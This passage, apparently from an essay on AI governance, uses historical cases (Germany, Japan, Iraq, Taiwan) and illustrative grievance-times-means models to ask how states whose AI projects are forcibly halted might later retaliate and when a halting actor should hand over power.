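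The bans after 1945 were harsher in some ways. The Allies stopped applied nuclear research, rocketry and aircraft design in Germany and dismantled hundreds of factories. In Japan, American soldiers sank the cyclotrons, and the occupation authorities forbade even the teaching of aeronautics. But the restrictions on Japan had ended by 1952 and most of those on West Germany by 1955, and both countries received a great deal of American aid. Neither tried to take revenge. Some of Japan's idle aircraft engineers joined the railways and helped design the bullet train, which opened in 1964.

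Even-handedness does not explain the difference, because the victors of 1945 kept their own nuclear and rocket programmes and took many German engineers home to work on them. A quick change in German opinion does not explain it either. In American surveys during the first years of the occupation, about half of Germans still called Nazism a good idea badly carried out.

The length of the bans, the aid and the lifting of restrictions are plausible explanations for why grievances faded after 1945 but lasted after 1918, but nobody can separate their effects from those of everything else that changed. By the end of 1945, the Allies had destroyed the German and Japanese armed forces and occupied both countries. West Germany and Japan soon needed American protection from the Soviet Union, and their economies then grew for twenty years. After its defeat in 1918, Germany kept its government offices,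 most of its territory and the belief that it had not really lost. A halting actor could copy the aid and set an end date, but it could not arrange a common enemy. If it disabled datacentres from a distance, as a pivotal act might, the halted states would be much like Germany in 1919, with their institutions intact and many citizens convinced that they would have won.

### Iraq's inspectors and Taiwan's reactor

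Iraq's disarmament after the Gulf War shows what United Nations authority can add. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and economic sanctions were to stay in place until it complied. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. The American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended his nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it, though he hoped to rebuild his weapons once the sanctions ended.

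The inspections halted Iraq's weapons programs, but the UN's approval did little to make Iraq's rulers accept the halt. They hid documents, blocked inspectors at gates and accused them of spying. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to gather its own intelligence, which damaged the inspectors' standing even among governments that had supported them. Like the treaty of 1919, the Security Council's resolution made a wider promise that was never kept, in this case a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

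The sanctions gave Saddam a grievance he could exaggerate. A 1999 UNICEF survey suggested about half a million excess deaths among Iraqi children. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had manipulated the figures. Sanctions did cause real hardship, which made the false number easy to believe. A state whose AI project was halted would also control its own statistics, and it could blame a bad decade on the loss of its AI.

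Taiwan is the most encouraging case. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute and a CIA spy, fled to the United States with the agency's help. Within weeks the United States made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor and dismantle a plant for separating plutonium. Taiwan had promised in the 1970s, also under American pressure, to give up such work, but had quietly continued. After 1988 it is not known to have tried again. In July 1995, when China was firing missiles into the sea nearby, President Lee Teng-hui said that Taiwan should again study the question of nuclear weapons, but he soon ruled out building them.

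Taiwan did not retaliate against the United States, and few Taiwanese seem to resent it for the closure of their nuclear weapons programme. People were angry at Chang instead, and former military leaders called him a traitor. Taiwan depended on American weapons and protection against China, so punishing the United States would have endangered Taiwan itself. The programme was also secret, so the public had never taken pride in it. Neither reason for restraint would apply to a great power with a famous AI industry.

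| Case | Length of the halt | Did the halting side restrain itself too? | Help for the halted side | Later conduct | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany after 1919 | No end date; Germany repudiated it in 1935 | It promised to, with little result | Loans from 1924, alongside reparations | Secret rearmament, then war | Depression; a defeat many Germans denied |
| West Germany after 1945 | About ten years | No | Large-scale aid, later an alliance | Permitted research | Total defeat, occupation, fear of the Soviet Union |
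| Japan after 1945 | About seven years | No | Large-scale aid, later an alliance | Permitted research | Total defeat, occupation |
| Iraq after 1991 | No end date; sanctions lasted until 2003 | No | None; sanctions instead | Concealment, but no known nuclear restart | Continuing conflict with the United States |
| Taiwan after 1988 | Still in force | No | Arms and protection | No known restart | Dependence on the United States |

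None of the halting powers in the table gave up the technology they halted elsewhere, so these cases cannot test whether doing so would help. They offer some evidence that aid and alliance help, because every halted country that received lasting protection stayed quiet. But the protection also made those countries dependent, so we can't tell whether they stayed quiet out of gratitude or dependence.

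### Grievance multiplied by means

A grievance can weaken and still become more dangerous if the aggrieved party's power grows faster than its anger fades. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a halted state's grievance starts at 100 and halves every ten years, while its means to act start at 1 and double every five. After ten years the grievance is 50 and the means are 4, so their product has risen from 100 to 200. It goes on doubling every ten years:

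100 × 2^(−t/10) × 2^(t/5) = 100 × 2^(t/10)

Suppose instead that the grievance follows a long-tailed curve, dropping to 50 in the first year and then losing 5 points each time the number of years doubles. It would be at 45 after two years and 40 after four. These figures are invented, but they follow the same general shape as McCullough and colleagues' curve.

| Years since the halt | Halving grievance, growing means | Long-tailed grievance, growing means | Halving grievance, stable means | Long-tailed grievance, stable means |
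|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 134 | 50 | 33 |
| 20 | 400 | 454 | 25 | 28 |
| 30 | 800 | 1,630 | 13 | 25 |

A grievance with a long tail looks less dangerous after ten years than one without, but twice as dangerous after thirty. If the means to retaliate stay the same, the danger (grievance multiplied by means) falls over time in both cases. The growth of means therefore matters more than how fast people forgive, at least for the first few decades.

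The product p × G cannot keep doubling for ever, because p, the probability that a reprisal succeeds, cannot exceed 100 per cent. If p starts at 5 per cent and doubles every five years, it reaches that limit after about 22 years. Suppose that G follows the curves above, and that the cost of retaliating, C, is 15. Retaliation is worthwhile only when p × G > C, and p × G starts at 5, so at first nobody retaliates. If the grievance halves every ten years, retaliation is worthwhile from about year 16 to year 27, after which the state no longer cares enough. If the grievance has a long tail, retaliation is worthwhile from year 17 to year 128.

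Forgiveness curves describe only the part of G that comes from revenge. The value of deterring another halt or recovering a loss may suddenly drop to zero or never fade.

### Choosing the date of the handover

If the halting actor keeps its power for ten years and holds p, the chance that a reprisal succeeds, at 5 per cent throughout, the halted state's means start to grow only in year 10. With a halving grievance, this delay makes the actor safe, because by the time a reprisal is certain to succeed, in about year 32, the grievance G has dropped to 11, which is less than what the state would lose by acting. With a long-tailed grievance, the same delay moves the start of the danger from year 17 to year 28, but the danger still lasts until year 128.

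| Grievance | Retaliation pays after an immediate handover | Retaliation pays after a handover in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every ten years | Years 16 to 27 | Never |
| Long tail | Years 17 to 128 | Years 28 to 128 |
| Starts to fade only at the handover, then halves every ten years | Years 16 to 27 | Years 26 to 37 |

The last row may be the most realistic. McCullough and colleagues measured time from a single offence that was over, but a halted state would keep losing something every year the ban remained in force. Serbia's anger over Kosovo and the Tatars' long exile suggest that people do not start to forgive while the loss continues. In that case, waiting would only postpone the eleven dangerous years that the actor's leaders would face after stepping down, until they were older and might have fewer friends in government.

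Giving states more to lose by retaliating would help more than waiting. If trade and aid raised C from 15 to 25, the state with a halving grievance would never retaliate, even after an immediate handover. For the long-tailed grievance, the dangerous period would shrink from more than a century to about eleven years (year 21 to year 32). Vietnam's exporters and Taiwan's generals had something to lose by quarrelling with the United States. An actor that halted rival projects and then stayed in power for years by threats alone would not build such ties.

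An early handover has a serious drawback, because anger is then at its height. On the long-tailed curve, half the anger fades in the first year, so an actor that expects this pattern has some reason to delay the handover by a year or two but little reason to delay it by ten. It could use that time to pay compensation and to transfer control of the ban to an agency that stays strong after the actor has gone. The agency would keep the halted states from building AI weapons for a reprisal, but it could not stop them from recovering in other ways.

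Announcing the date in advance might also discourage early reprisals. A halted state that expects to get its ordinary computing back in eighteen months risks losing it by attacking now, much as the owner of stored chips does. The state would have reason to doubt the promise, but the actor could make it easier to believe by returning some of the computing early.
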